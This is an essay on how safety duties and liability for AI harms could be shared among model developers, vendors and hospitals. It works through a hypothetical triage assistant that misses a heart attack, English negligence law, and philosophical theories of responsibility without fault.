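# Sharing safety duties among AI developers and deployers without proof of fault

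## Fault, liability and safety duties in the AI supply chain

A safety duty is an obligation to prevent harm to other people. Some safety duties follow from wrongdoing, such as a company's duty to clean up a river it carelessly poisoned. Others come with a position and don't imply wrongdoing. A car maker, for example, must fit seat belts even if none of its cars has ever hurt anyone. States and industry bodies can assign position-based duties to the companies that build AI models and the organisations that use them. They may choose a company because of its place in the chain of production, because it has the skill and money to act, or because it profits. The choice is difficult for AI because one product often passes through several companies, which differ greatly in how much danger they create and how much they can do about it.

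### One product, several companies

In a hypothetical case, a hospital in England uses a triage assistant, software that reads a patient's description of their symptoms and suggests how soon a doctor should see them. A small vendor built the assistant on a language model that it rents from a large AI company. The assistant rates a woman's chest pain as non-urgent, and the nurse on duty, who has seen the tool get hundreds of cases right, agrees. The woman waits four hours and suffers lasting heart damage.

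The large company is a developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model or substantially modifies one. It sells access to a general-purpose model, which customers can adapt to many tasks and build their own products on. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to users. The vendor can be either: a developer if it substantially modifies the model, a deployer in so far as it offers the finished system to users. The nurse is the user. The patient is a bystander, with no say in the choice of tool and no contract with the people who made it. (The EU's AI Act has its own set of roles, with legal duties attached to each.)

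People in the field describe the AI supply chain as a stream. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) illustrates this with a clinical system from the COVID-19 pandemic, with data collection and model training upstream and clinical use and monitoring downstream. According to the Institute, a deployer often needs to know how the companies upstream built the system before it can meet its own legal responsibilities. It also needs a way to report problems to whichever supplier can best fix them.

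### Who acts, who pays for the work, who pays for the harm

Under fault-based liability, a party must pay for harm only if it was careless or meant the harm, so the patient must show that someone in the supply chain was at fault. Under strict liability, a party must pay for the harm its activity or defective product caused, however careful it was. The patient would still have to prove the defect and the causal link, which is hard when the product is a language model. No-fault compensation requires no wrongdoer and usually no defendant. A fund, which might draw on a levy on AI companies or on general taxation, pays people who suffered a certain kind of injury, and the patient has to show only that hers is of that kind.

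All of these move money after an injury. A forward-looking duty requires someone to act to prevent future harm, whether or not they have done wrong. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is an example. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) points to the Act's emphasis on proactive measures such as risk assessments, with criminal sanctions for organisations that fail. An employer who skips the assessment is at fault, but the duty to do it existed before that fault. How easily a duty can be breached depends on its wording. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a duty of care, which a person meets by performing as a reasonable person in the same function would, with an absolute duty, which applies whatever the effort, time or cost.

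The party that must act to prevent harm can differ from the party that pays for that work, and a third party may pay when prevention fails. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against hospitals in the National Health Service, advises hospitals to train staff in an AI tool's limitations, watch for "drift" in its performance over time, and record which version was in use when. The hospital therefore does the work. It also bears the burden, meaning the money, staff, delay or lost business involved in carrying out a safety duty, unless someone arranges otherwise. For example, the vendor could absorb the cost of monitoring, or AI companies could jointly pay for some of the work through an industry standards body, which they fund to write safety rules for them and check compliance. If the patient sues the hospital for negligence and wins, the money comes from NHS Resolution's indemnity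 scheme, which pools contributions from many hospitals.

A safety floor, the minimum level of safety that a rule requires of a given party, determines only who must act. If a regulator requires every triage product to catch 99% of heart attacks, the vendor may still be unable to afford the tests, and someone still has to decide what happens to the patients whose heart attacks are among the 1% missed.

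Much of the muddle comes from the word "responsible". Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, separate four senses of it:

- Causal responsibility means being a cause of an event, though not necessarily the main one. The large company, the vendor, the hospital, the nurse and the software all qualify.
- Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties attached to a position. This is the forward-looking sense.
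- Legal liability means exposure to a legal sanction, such as an order to pay damages.
- Moral responsibility means being the author of what happened, or being open to blame for it.

On their account, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it can't hold a duty, owe money or deserve blame. Anyone else can easily be responsible in one of these senses but not another. The large company may be one cause of the patient's injury and owe her nothing, while the hospital may owe her a great deal without having done anything blameworthy.

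People assign roles, so they can assign them badly. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should have a clear description, suit its context, be within the actor's capabilities given the support available, and not conflict with the actor's other duties. A rule that required one night nurse to catch every error the triage assistant made would not meet the capability condition.

### Contract first, then negligence

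England and Wales have no general statute on AI liability, so their law shows what happens without one. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by a group of senior lawyers on how that law treats unintended harm. The Taskforce is industry-led and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges (5RB, *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*). The statement doesn't bind the courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya predicts in *AI and liability* (2026) that judges will find it persuasive.

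Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce as calling contract the "primary basis" for allocating liability within an AI supply chain. The hospital case involves two contracts, one between the large company and the vendor and one between the vendor and the hospital. Each may include warranties about how the product performs, indemnities (promises to reimburse the other side), caps on damages and exclusions of liability. The companies can split the risk however they like within ordinary legal limits. The patient signed neither contract, so the terms determine which companies bear the loss but give her no claim of her own.

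She would usually claim in negligence. She must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused her foreseeable loss. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a detailed summary of the statement, the duty is harder to establish further up the supply chain. A clinician owes it whether or not software is involved. The developer of a narrow application may owe it if the developer knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would probably be hard for the clinician to spot and would probably cause harm. The developer of a general-purpose model probably doesn't owe it for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because customers can use such a model in so many ways.

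That last point has limited reach, since a company that advertised its model to makers of medical software would struggle to argue that triage was an unforeseeable use. Freshfields reports that the Taskforce also thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

By the Taskforce's reasoning, a vendor that issues software updates to address risks is more likely to have taken on a duty of care, so diligence could increase its exposure to liability. A&O Shearman's lawyers acknowledge this perverse incentive but expect vendors to worry more that withholding a needed fix would make an injury, and a lawsuit, more likely.

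Strict liability plays little part in English law on harm from AI. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it for defective products, but the Taskforce reads the Act as generally covering AI only when it is built into a physical product. A scanner with built-in AI may therefore qualify, but the triage assistant probably doesn't because it is pure software. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, is considering whether to change this, and legislators elsewhere have proposed strict liability bills. The Taskforce says "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so until the law changes, people in England who are harmed without anyone being at fault will mostly bear the loss themselves.

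Hospitals are an important exception because their duty to keep patients safe is "non-delegable", meaning they can hand the work to someone else but keep the duty. A&O Shearman reports that an NHS hospital could therefore be liable for harm from a fault in a third party's diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps. Whittaker, who sat in the expert group behind the statement, writes more firmly in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the hospital cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect was the developer's fault. Either way, English law already contains a safety duty that a careful party can breach, though it is unclear how far that duty extends. A triage model that is right 98% of the time will be wrong 2% of the time even when nothing is broken, and a court would have to decide whether such an error counts as a fault in the tool.

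After paying compensation, the hospital can try to recover the money from companies further up the supply chain. It can rely on an indemnity in its contract with the vendor, or ask a court for a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. But it can claim a contribution only from a party that is itself liable for the same damage. If the vendor and the large company were careful and owe the patient nothing, a hospital without an indemnity bears the whole cost.

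### Why the patient may find nobody at fault

Apart from any claim based on the hospital's special duty, the patient must prove that somebody was careless. Nobody chose the output that hurt her. The vendor wrote no rule that chest pain like hers can wait, and a slightly different description might have produced a different rating. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, says in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a government press release, that generative AI "can behave differently in different circumstances". Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that scholars frequently conclude from such features that developers and deployers should not be liable, and attributes this to an assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. The inference seems too quick, because anyone who builds a triage tool can predict that it will sometimes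 underrate an emergency, even if nobody could have predicted this particular mistake. Negligence law generally requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, rather than the exact way it happened.

The bigger obstacle is that everyone may have behaved sensibly. Under the *Bolam* test, English courts do not find a clinician negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. If it was reasonable for the nurse to rely on the assistant, the defence will say that there was no breach and the claim fails, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains. The patient would then have to turn to the companies that developed or supplied the tool. But the vendor may have tested the assistant on thousands of past cases, and the large company may have warned its customers about medical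 use. Even good engineering leaves some risk, and Ryan and colleagues argue that it may be unfair to hold a developer responsible for an accident after it exercised due diligence. They also describe the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a complex system that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result.

If somebody was careless, the proof is probably held further up the supply chain. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to the Taskforce's draft, gives the example of a fridge that catches fire after a software update. The injured owner has the fridge but is unlikely to have access to the software running it. Capsticks' *AI Arriving?* adds that in hospital claims, getting sensitive commercial information is not straightforward, and the range of experts needed makes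 a case very costly.

The Taskforce partly answers this by noting that judges can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records, and that experts can rerun a system with different inputs to see what would have happened. The final statement also endorses "material contribution", under which, if several parties each breached a duty and together caused one injury, the claimant may need to show only that a given party contributed materially. This helps when causes are hard to separate, but not when a patient can't show a breach in the first place. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warned at the draft stage that uncertainty over causation would make it difficult for injured people to find a lawyer willing to take the risk.

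Contracts may have moved the cost away from the party that could have reduced the danger. AI vendors have been reluctant to offer detailed liability cover for downstream uses, according to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*. The small vendor of the triage assistant is in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". A large customer may refuse to let it disclaim liability, and an even larger supplier may refuse to share any. If the vendor does manage to pass the risk on to its customer, the hospital bears it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported an early finding by the UK government that businesses using AI may be "on the hook" for risks that emerge further up the chain and that they can't fully understand or mitigate.

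Claims still tend to fall on those at the end of the supply chain. NHS Resolution considers it "far more likely" that patients will pursue the hospital than the developer. The individual clinician can also become a "liability sink", absorbing blame for outputs that they did not create and may not have understood well enough to correct. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, that doctors should not automatically absorb liability for tools that others developed or supplied.

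### Duties held in full and duties divided

A shared duty is a safety duty that several parties hold, either each in full or each in part. The difference matters when one party cannot pay. Suppose a patient loses £600,000, and a court finds both an AI vendor and a hospital liable, with the vendor's share set at two thirds. Joint and several liability lets the victim claim the whole loss from any liable party, which may then recover the others' shares from them. The patient can therefore collect all £600,000 from the hospital, which can then pursue the vendor for £400,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the hospital bears that £400,000 as well as its own share. If the court had instead divided the liability, so that each party owed the patient only its own share, she would collect £200,000 from the hospital and bear the vendor's unpaid £400,000 herself.

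Forward-looking duties work in a similar way. If the large company, the vendor and the hospital must each make sure that the assistant doesn't miss heart attacks, the other two may catch one party's lapse. But the same work is done three times, and each may assume that the others are doing it. Dividing the duty avoids this repetition. The large company documents what its model does badly, the vendor tests the assistant on triage cases, and the hospital trains its nurses and monitors results. However, this can leave gaps between the parties' tasks. If the large company updates its model in March and the vendor last tested in January, somebody has to repeat the tests, but that task may not be assigned to anyone.

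In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up by the UK's medicines regulator, recommended dividing safety duties. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a "shared-responsibility model" in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals, regulators and others each have distinct responsibilities. Contracts between manufacturer and provider would set out the risk controls each has promised, partly so that frontline staff don't bear full responsibility for what happens after deployment. The government has not yet formally responded.

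The two forms can also coexist. A hospital with a non-delegable duty can divide the tasks as finely as it likes, with the vendor testing and the large company documenting, and still owe the patient the full duty.

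## Moral arguments for duties that do not depend on blame

A hospital with a non-delegable duty can choose its software carefully, train its nurses well and still owe an injured patient money, which many people at first find unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts set three conditions for moral responsibility: the person had some influence on the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to choose. Computers complicate all three. The Encyclopedia's classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the researchers who analysed the case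 found it hard to blame any one person.

Still, people plainly did their jobs badly in that case, while a missed heart attack in the triage example might involve no bad work at all. Some philosophers argue that a party can owe something even then, because it helped cause the harm, takes part in the system that produces such harms, or has someone depending on it for protection.

### Harm from harmless acts

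The first argument comes from Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) discusses "distributed moral actions", which are good or bad results of interactions that each carry no moral weight, or too little to matter. Suppose the large AI company changes its model to write shorter summaries, the vendor cuts two questions to save patients time, and the hospital moves a nurse from the front desk to a ward. None of these decisions would trouble anyone, but together they could cause a patient's jaw pain, a sign of a heart attack, to be left out of the summary without anyone noticing.

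Floridi thinks ordinary ethics struggles with such cases because it focuses on intentions, which don't combine the way causes do. If Alice and Bob each intend a different act, and the two acts together cause a disaster, it doesn't follow that either of them intended the disaster. An ethics that judges only intended acts then has nobody to hold responsible. Floridi starts instead with whoever is affected. If they are worse off, something needs correcting, whatever anyone intended.

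The method for correcting it borrows from neural networks, the layered programs behind modern AI. Training sends the error in a network's output back through the layers and adjusts the connections that produced it. Floridi treats a group of people and organisations in the same way, in five steps:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Send responsibility back through the network, so that every agent in it is by default equally and fully responsible.
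4. Correct the outcome, using laws, codes of conduct, incentives or social pressure.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

An agent may carry a smaller share than the default in step three, or none if it can show that it had no involvement in the interactions that led to the harm. The company that supplies the hospital's payroll software would easily qualify for this exemption, but the developer of the language model would not, however careful it had been.

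Floridi also wants the rule to be common knowledge in advance, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public announcement can create common knowledge. Parties who know that they will all be held responsible for a harm have a reason to restrain themselves and one another, so the harm may never happen and step five may not be needed. For example, a vendor would have a reason to question the large company about its next update before accepting it.

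Floridi's theory is about moral answerability for outcomes. He calls strict liability "more an inspiration than a template", and a company could be responsible in his sense without owing anyone damages. He also says that the paper is about attributing responsibility for what has happened, as opposed to an obligation to see that something happens, so it does not yet offer a theory of forward-looking duties. A vendor that knows it will have to answer for missed heart attacks has a reason to test for them, but another principle is needed to determine how many tests it must run and on which patients.

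Floridi defines a responsible agent as one open to praise or blame for the outcome, but later says the aim is to prevent harm rather than to blame or punish. The second position is easier to defend, because it can make good sense to ask a company to help prevent the next accident even when it took every reasonable precaution and there is little reason to blame it.

Floridi also counts some computer programs as agents in the network, provided they can act with some autonomy, interact and learn. Porter and colleagues deny that an AI system can hold a duty. Their view is the practical one for assigning safety work, because an AI system such as a triage assistant can't do things like hire a tester.

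### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates the method with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held all three cyclists entirely responsible, not just the one who joined the pair, because any of them could easily correct the situation. Cyclists in a pair therefore have to take care that nobody joins them, as well as not joining other pairs.

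The law allowed up to three boats to moor side by side outside harbours on the river Merwede. A fourth tied up alongside three others. In 1931 the court held only the fourth responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to fix the problem.

The two cases have the same causal structure, since every boat is needed to make a row of four, just as every cyclist is needed to make a row of three. The courts distinguished them by how easily each party could have prevented or ended the violation. This fits poorly with Floridi's default rule, which releases agents who had no involvement. The first three boats were clearly involved, but they were not held responsible because they could do little about the violation.

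Floridi proposes a sliding scale between the two cases, with each agent responsible in proportion to its ability to avoid the outcome. If one of the three moored boats could easily have moved, it would carry some responsibility. Two cyclists chained together, on their way to a locksmith, would be in a different position from a pair who could separate at will. This seems right, but it changes the theory a good deal. Causation now determines which agents could be responsible, and ability largely determines how responsible each one is. Economists have a similar concept, the "cheapest cost avoider", which is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

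An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can often act quickly to prevent harm, because it can change the model or cut off access. If customers have downloaded the model and run it themselves, the developer may have no way to correct their copies, but it did have a chance to test the model before release. How easily the developer could have prevented harm therefore depends on whether we consider the time before or after release, and a fair rule would probably place more of a downloadable model's safety work before release.

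The comparison is limited because cyclists can tell they are breaking the rule by counting to three, while a vendor can't see when a new combination of harmless changes along its supply chain has become dangerous. Besides common knowledge of the rule, the companies therefore need to know what the others are doing, which is an argument for duties to share information.

### Duties from taking part

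Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, developed a different argument in response to campaigns against sweatshops. In *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*, Young (2004) asks whether shoppers, universities and clothing brands in rich countries owe anything to garment workers abroad. The brands at first said they owed nothing because they didn't operate the factories.

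The supply chains were long enough to make that denial sound reasonable. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through a US importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a local contractor, which used subcontracted factories, and some of those sent work out to people sewing at home. Factory owners at the bottom were often close to insolvency and could say with some truth that they had little room to raise wages. That could never excuse having workers beaten, but it meant that punishing one owner would leave the next under the same pressures.

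Young's solution is the "social connection model". Everyone who contributes by their actions to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change those processes. She contrasts this with a "liability model", in which she includes strict liability as well as fault, so her distinction isn't the one between careless and careful parties. It has five parts:

- Liability picks out particular agents and tends to clear everyone else. Under the social connection model, a factory manager's guilt does not clear the brand.
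- Liability treats harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state. Young asks whether the normal state is itself acceptable.
- Liability mostly looks back at a finished event, while social connection mostly looks ahead to harm that will continue unless someone intervenes.
- The responsibility is shared, because nobody can isolate the part that each participant played.
- Participants can discharge it only by acting together. One shopper who stops buying a brand changes nothing in the factories.

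Young wants this model to supplement liability rather than replace it. She also has a tactical reason for leaving blame out. People who are blamed become defensive and look for someone else to accuse, and in a long supply chain they can always find someone. An AI vendor might blame the model, the model's developer might blame the vendor's instructions, and both might blame the nurse.

Parties can share a responsibility unequally. In her 2004 essay, Young weighs connection, power and privilege. Her posthumous 2011 book, *Responsibility for Justice*, gives four grounds for deciding what each party should do. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* summarises them as power over the problem, privilege, interest and "collective ability".

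Power is the simplest ground to apply to AI. The developer of a widely used model can change what thousands of other products do, and a large hospital group can refuse to buy a product until the vendor tests it properly. Privilege means benefiting from existing arrangements. Young thinks privileged people owe more because they have resources and can adapt without serious hardship, and explicitly not because they are to blame. On this ground, a profitable AI company would owe more than a struggling one even if both had behaved equally well.

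Interest is a more surprising basis for responsibility, since the people with the greatest interest in change are often the victims. Young argues that garment workers share responsibility for improving their conditions, partly because they know things that outsiders don't. She cites research finding that employer-run monitoring schemes that don't meaningfully involve workers are often ineffective or even harmful. It is reasonable to say that patients and nurses should help decide what gets monitored, with support from people who have more power, but it would be harsh to tell the patient with heart damage that she has a duty to fix triage software. Collective ability, the capacity to organise with others, is a reason to rely on existing bodies, such as professional associations or an industry standards body.

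Mattias Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020), separates two parts of Young's theory. Taking part in an unjust process determines who has a responsibility, and the four grounds guide what those people should do. Gunnemyr argues that taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility. People who could greatly reduce child prostitution seem to have a responsibility to do so even if they have no connection with it. Conversely, a participant may have an excuse or a more important obligation elsewhere. The criticism also applies to AI, since a security researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a triage tool should surely tell someone, even if they neither built nor use the tool.

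Young's theory also needs some adapting before a regulator can use it. Her subject is structural injustice, in which social processes put large groups of people under systematic threat of domination or deprivation. A single missed heart attack doesn't fit that description, though a tool that regularly underrated women's symptoms might. And she leaves open which actions would fulfill the responsibility, which suits a citizen deciding which campaign to join but not a company that needs to know whether it has complied.

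Young comes closer to regulation when she discusses labour standards. A typical justification for them is that a state-enforced minimum keeps less scrupulous employers from underselling decent ones. The same reasoning supports a safety floor for AI, because a vendor that pays for thorough testing would otherwise compete with vendors that skip it.

### Duties to people who depend on you

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that we have special responsibilities towards people whose interests are especially vulnerable to our actions and choices. The more we can affect them, the stronger the responsibility. We can have these responsibilities without having contributed to a harm or taken part in an unjust system. On Goodin's view, a doctor's duty to a patient comes mainly from the patient's dependence, although people often explain it by pointing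 to a promise or a professional role.

Young reports a similar idea from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that institutions leave some people more exposed than others to coercion, domination or deprivation, and that those who can do more about that exposure have greater obligations.

The woman with chest pain, who had no say in the choice of triage assistant, is vulnerable in this way. She depends most obviously on the hospital. But if the underlying model misreads descriptions of heart symptoms and only its developer can retrain it, she depends on the developer too, although neither has heard of the other. This argument works well for long supply chains because a party's duty depends on what it can do for the person at the end, rather than on how close the two are.

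It is less helpful when she depends on several companies at once. Goodin's separate idea of "task responsibility" helps with this. As Young describes it, a person's position brings duties to ensure certain results, with some discretion over the means. If others neglect their tasks, that person may have to make up for it. A hospital that discovered its vendor had stopped testing could not simply carry on and say that testing was the vendor's job.

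Young objects that existing institutions may define the tasks badly. A retailer's lawyer and its spokeswoman can both do their jobs well while sweatshops continue, and nobody may have the job of protecting workers who try to organise a union. The AI supply chain has a similar gap when no contract assigns retesting after a model update, and somebody has to create that task before anyone can be responsible for it.

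### Fairness to the careful

The obvious objection to all these views is that they burden people who have done nothing wrong. Floridi accepts this in part, since he thinks some situations are tragic and a person may be responsible for a result that they could not have prevented. He cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who argued that we are responsible for the outcomes of our interventions even when bad luck makes them bad.

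Floridi also replies that people know the rule in advance, so a Dutch cyclist who dislikes it can ride alone. But advance notice is much more useful to some people than to others, and Floridi concedes in a footnote that a successful executive can challenge a boss or resign more easily than a young employee can. In the hospital case, the large AI company chose to sell to medical customers and could stop. The vendor has fewer options, particularly if only one supplier's model is good enough, and the nurse has almost none. Notice therefore justifies a heavier duty for the company than for the nurse.

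What the duty requires also matters. Barry and Ferracioli, in their review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2013), distinguish the grounds for holding someone liable from what the person is liable to. Someone can be liable to bear a burden without being liable to blame. Requiring a careful developer to run extra tests burdens the developer without accusing it of anything, so the unfairness objection is much weaker against such a requirement than against a public finding of guilt.

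Barry and Ferracioli also doubt that we need a new kind of responsibility as often as Young thinks. An unsafe factory may be the owner's fault, but the clothing companies that demanded faster deliveries and ever lower prices can be at fault too. If two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires merge, both are liable even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. On their account, people can be liable for an unjust system if they help to sustain it, can find out what would improve it and can act without great sacrifice.

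This is a useful warning for AI, because a company that changes its model without telling medical customers may look like one innocent contributor among many when it was in fact careless. Better records might reveal that ordinary negligence caused much of the harm that seems faultless. Some faultless harm would still remain, because even a carefully built and carefully used triage tool misses some heart attacks.

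### When someone neglects the duty

Young holds that people who fail to act on their political responsibility may be criticised but not blamed. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to this in her foreword to Young's book, which *Structural Injustice and the Emotions* (Smyth, 2021) quotes. Nussbaum argues that a person who ought to take up a responsibility and doesn't is guilty of that failure once the time for action has passed, because otherwise anyone could escape the duty by waiting.

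Smyth defends Young against the charge of inconsistency. "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday, and Young's kind of responsibility might work similarly, always referring to what one should do from now on. But Smyth doesn't think people could live by such a concept, arguing that criticism and blame are socially and psychologically the same thing. If campaigners tell kind-hearted homeowners that they contribute to homelessness, the homeowners will probably feel guilty despite any assurances.

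Barry and Ferracioli also see practical problems. If past neglect doesn't count, people have less reason to act now, and the approach could penalize those who prepared. They imagine a country that can't afford to improve its working conditions because it wasted money on its military, and that asks more prudent countries to bear a larger share of the cost. The same could happen with AI vendors. If duties depended only on present capacity, a vendor that paid for a safety team would get extra work because another had spent its money on advertising.

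Nussbaum is right that breaking a safety duty is a fault, but the duty itself can arise without fault, as a British employer's duty to assess risks does. Young wanted to keep blame out altogether because she hoped to persuade shoppers and students to join a movement, which a regulator does not need to do. Barry and Ferracioli observe that counting past neglect would bring Young's model much closer to the liability model. That is not a serious drawback when the aim is to share safety duties. How to weigh past contribution, benefit and ability when dividing the cost is a separate problem.

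### Too many duty-holders, and too much caution

Young raises an objection to her own view: if everyone who takes part in a harmful process is responsible for it, nearly everyone may be responsible for nearly everything. She replies, in part, that feeling overwhelmed is no reason to narrow the moral claim, and that people should give priority to the gravest injustices and to those they have more capacity to influence. This is sensible advice for individuals, but it depends on their own judgement, and a company may judge its influence to be small because that suits its interests.

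Floridi shares the worry that "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". He would give every contributor full responsibility, so that adding another company doesn't reduce anyone's share. He expects that holding more people responsible will make it more likely that one of them calls for caution, but he offers no data for this. It could also make caution less likely, since parties that each hold the full duty may leave the checking to one another.

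The burden of caution can also fall on the wrong people. Floridi points out that a prudent cyclist might stop riding in pairs, or have to leave when a reckless third rider joins. Reckless drivers on a motorway are safe only because most other drivers take extra care. Floridi's mechanism requires only that the overall result improve, regardless of who does the work, and he admits that this is a problem of fair distribution.

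He suggests three remedies. The reckless party can still be individually responsible for its recklessness, the rules can scale responsibility to ability, and prudent parties can put pressure on imprudent ones, as when two cyclists complain to the third about the fine. The last remedy seems least promising in the AI industry, because cyclists are roughly equal in power, whereas a small vendor that complains too much to its model supplier may lose the contract.

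Prudent parties might also withdraw completely. Floridi acknowledges that full responsibility could stifle innovation and proposes incentives for taking reasonable, limited risks, such as liability insurance. In medicine, withdrawal can also make care less safe. A hospital that drops a useful triage tool protects itself from claims over the tool's errors, but its patients may wait longer to see a doctor.

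### Shared responsibility for AI

In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, the legal scholars Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) draw on Floridi and Young in a proposal for AI and other complex technologies. Their concern is cases in which legal liability doesn't match moral responsibility, because either nobody is liable or the wrong party is. They argue that design, deployment and use are no longer separate stages, since companies keep updating their systems after release and users supply the data that improves them. The people involved in each stage therefore have some influence over the other stages, though nobody has complete control.

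Custers and colleagues' main example is an autonomous drone that swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft, crashes and injures someone on the ground. The drone did what its makers intended, and probably prevented something much worse. Custers and colleagues think that the choice to build and fly the drone may still bring some responsibility, even though the injury might seem like mere bad luck, as if the person had been struck by lightning.

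They recognise three grounds for responsibility: fault, prevention and benefit. Nobody was at fault in the drone case, but the manufacturer and the operator are both responsible on the prevention ground because they could have considered more scenarios and made contingency plans. They also share responsibility on the benefit ground when the drone goes wrong, because both wanted what it offered.

Benefit is the weaker of these two grounds. Custers and colleagues say that all three grounds depend on some control or influence, but they also recommend benefit as the ground for cases in which developers and users can't prevent the harm. A party that profits but can't prevent the harm can help pay for safety work or compensation. It can't do the safety work itself, so benefit alone can't support a forward-looking duty to prevent the accident.

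Custers and colleagues cite Floridi's faultless responsibility with approval, but they would hold each contributor responsible in proportion to its control, not in full. They would also reverse the burden of proof, so that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove they had no control at all. Proving that they did nothing would not be enough. This would help a patient who can't see inside the supply chain, but it could also make many people with trivial influence liable. Proportional shares also have the drawback described earlier, that the patient loses the vendor's share if the vendor is bankrupt. In a footnote, Custers and colleagues recognise that suing ten parties could cost far more than suing one, and say procedural law would have to address this. They also accept that their approach may discourage innovation and leave some gaps.

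They would go further and give the parties fiduciary duties, which require the kind of loyalty and care a lawyer owes a client. It is hard to see how this would work for a general-purpose model. A fiduciary must normally avoid conflicts of interest and must not profit from the position without consent. An AI company serves thousands of customers with competing interests and sells its product for profit.

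Custers and colleagues separate a duty to signal a problem from a duty to solve it. The duty to signal is more modest and easier to adopt. An engineer who notices an environmental risk in a production process should report it, even if fixing it is someone else's job. A nurse who sees the triage assistant repeatedly underrate chest pain can't retrain the model, but can tell the hospital, which can tell the vendor, which can tell the developer. Like the three cyclists, each party can do its part with little effort, so the objection that the duty is unfair to the blameless is much weaker. The arrangement works only if someone receives the reports and has to respond, and Custers and colleagues note that the structures for this are often missing.

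## Principles for dividing the burden fairly

A nurse can report a suspicious triage rating in a few minutes, but testing an AI model before release and investigating incidents afterwards can occupy a team of paid specialists for months. Companies that agree to share this duty still have to settle how much each one owes. Young's four grounds (power, privilege, interest and collective ability) help identify who should do more, but they can't be used to calculate each company's share.

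Philosophers who write about climate change have argued since the 1990s over how to divide this kind of burden. Greenhouse gases come from countless sources, and the countries that suffer most from warming are often poor ones that emitted little. The philosophers have mostly debated three principles: a party should bear the burden according to its contribution to the problem, its benefit from the activity that causes the problem, or its ability to pay.

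### One fund, three bills

In this invented example, two AI developers, A and B, and the organisations that deploy their models set up a fund to test models and respond to incidents. The table gives each party's percentage share of the risk, the benefit and the ability to pay. Because the fund needs £100 million a year, each percentage is also the party's annual bill in millions of pounds under that principle.

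| | Contribution to risk | Benefit | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Developer B | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| All deployers | 10 | 40 | 10 |

Developer A saves £30 million a year if the fund sets contributions by benefit rather than by risk. The deployers pay four times as much under the benefit principle as they would if contributions were set by risk or ability to pay. Developer B will accept contributions based on risk or benefit, but not on ability to pay.

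The political philosopher David Miller observes in *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008) that negotiators tend to choose whichever principle of fairness suits them. He thinks arguing about principles still helps, because no country can propose "We do nothing, but everybody else does something" and expect others to find it fair.

### Paying for your share of the risk

Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), starts from a rule that parents everywhere teach their children, that they should clean up their own mess. People who know they will have to clean up have a reason not to make messes that cost more than they are worth. It is also unfair to take the benefits of an activity and leave other people with the costs. Shue concludes that a party that has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should bear extra burdens at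 least equal to that advantage.

Early factory owners didn't know that carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Shue argues that this is a reason not to punish them, for example by charging them double or triple damages, but that they can still be responsible for the damage itself. If I break something and expect you to clean it up, I am treating you as my servant, even if I broke it by accident.

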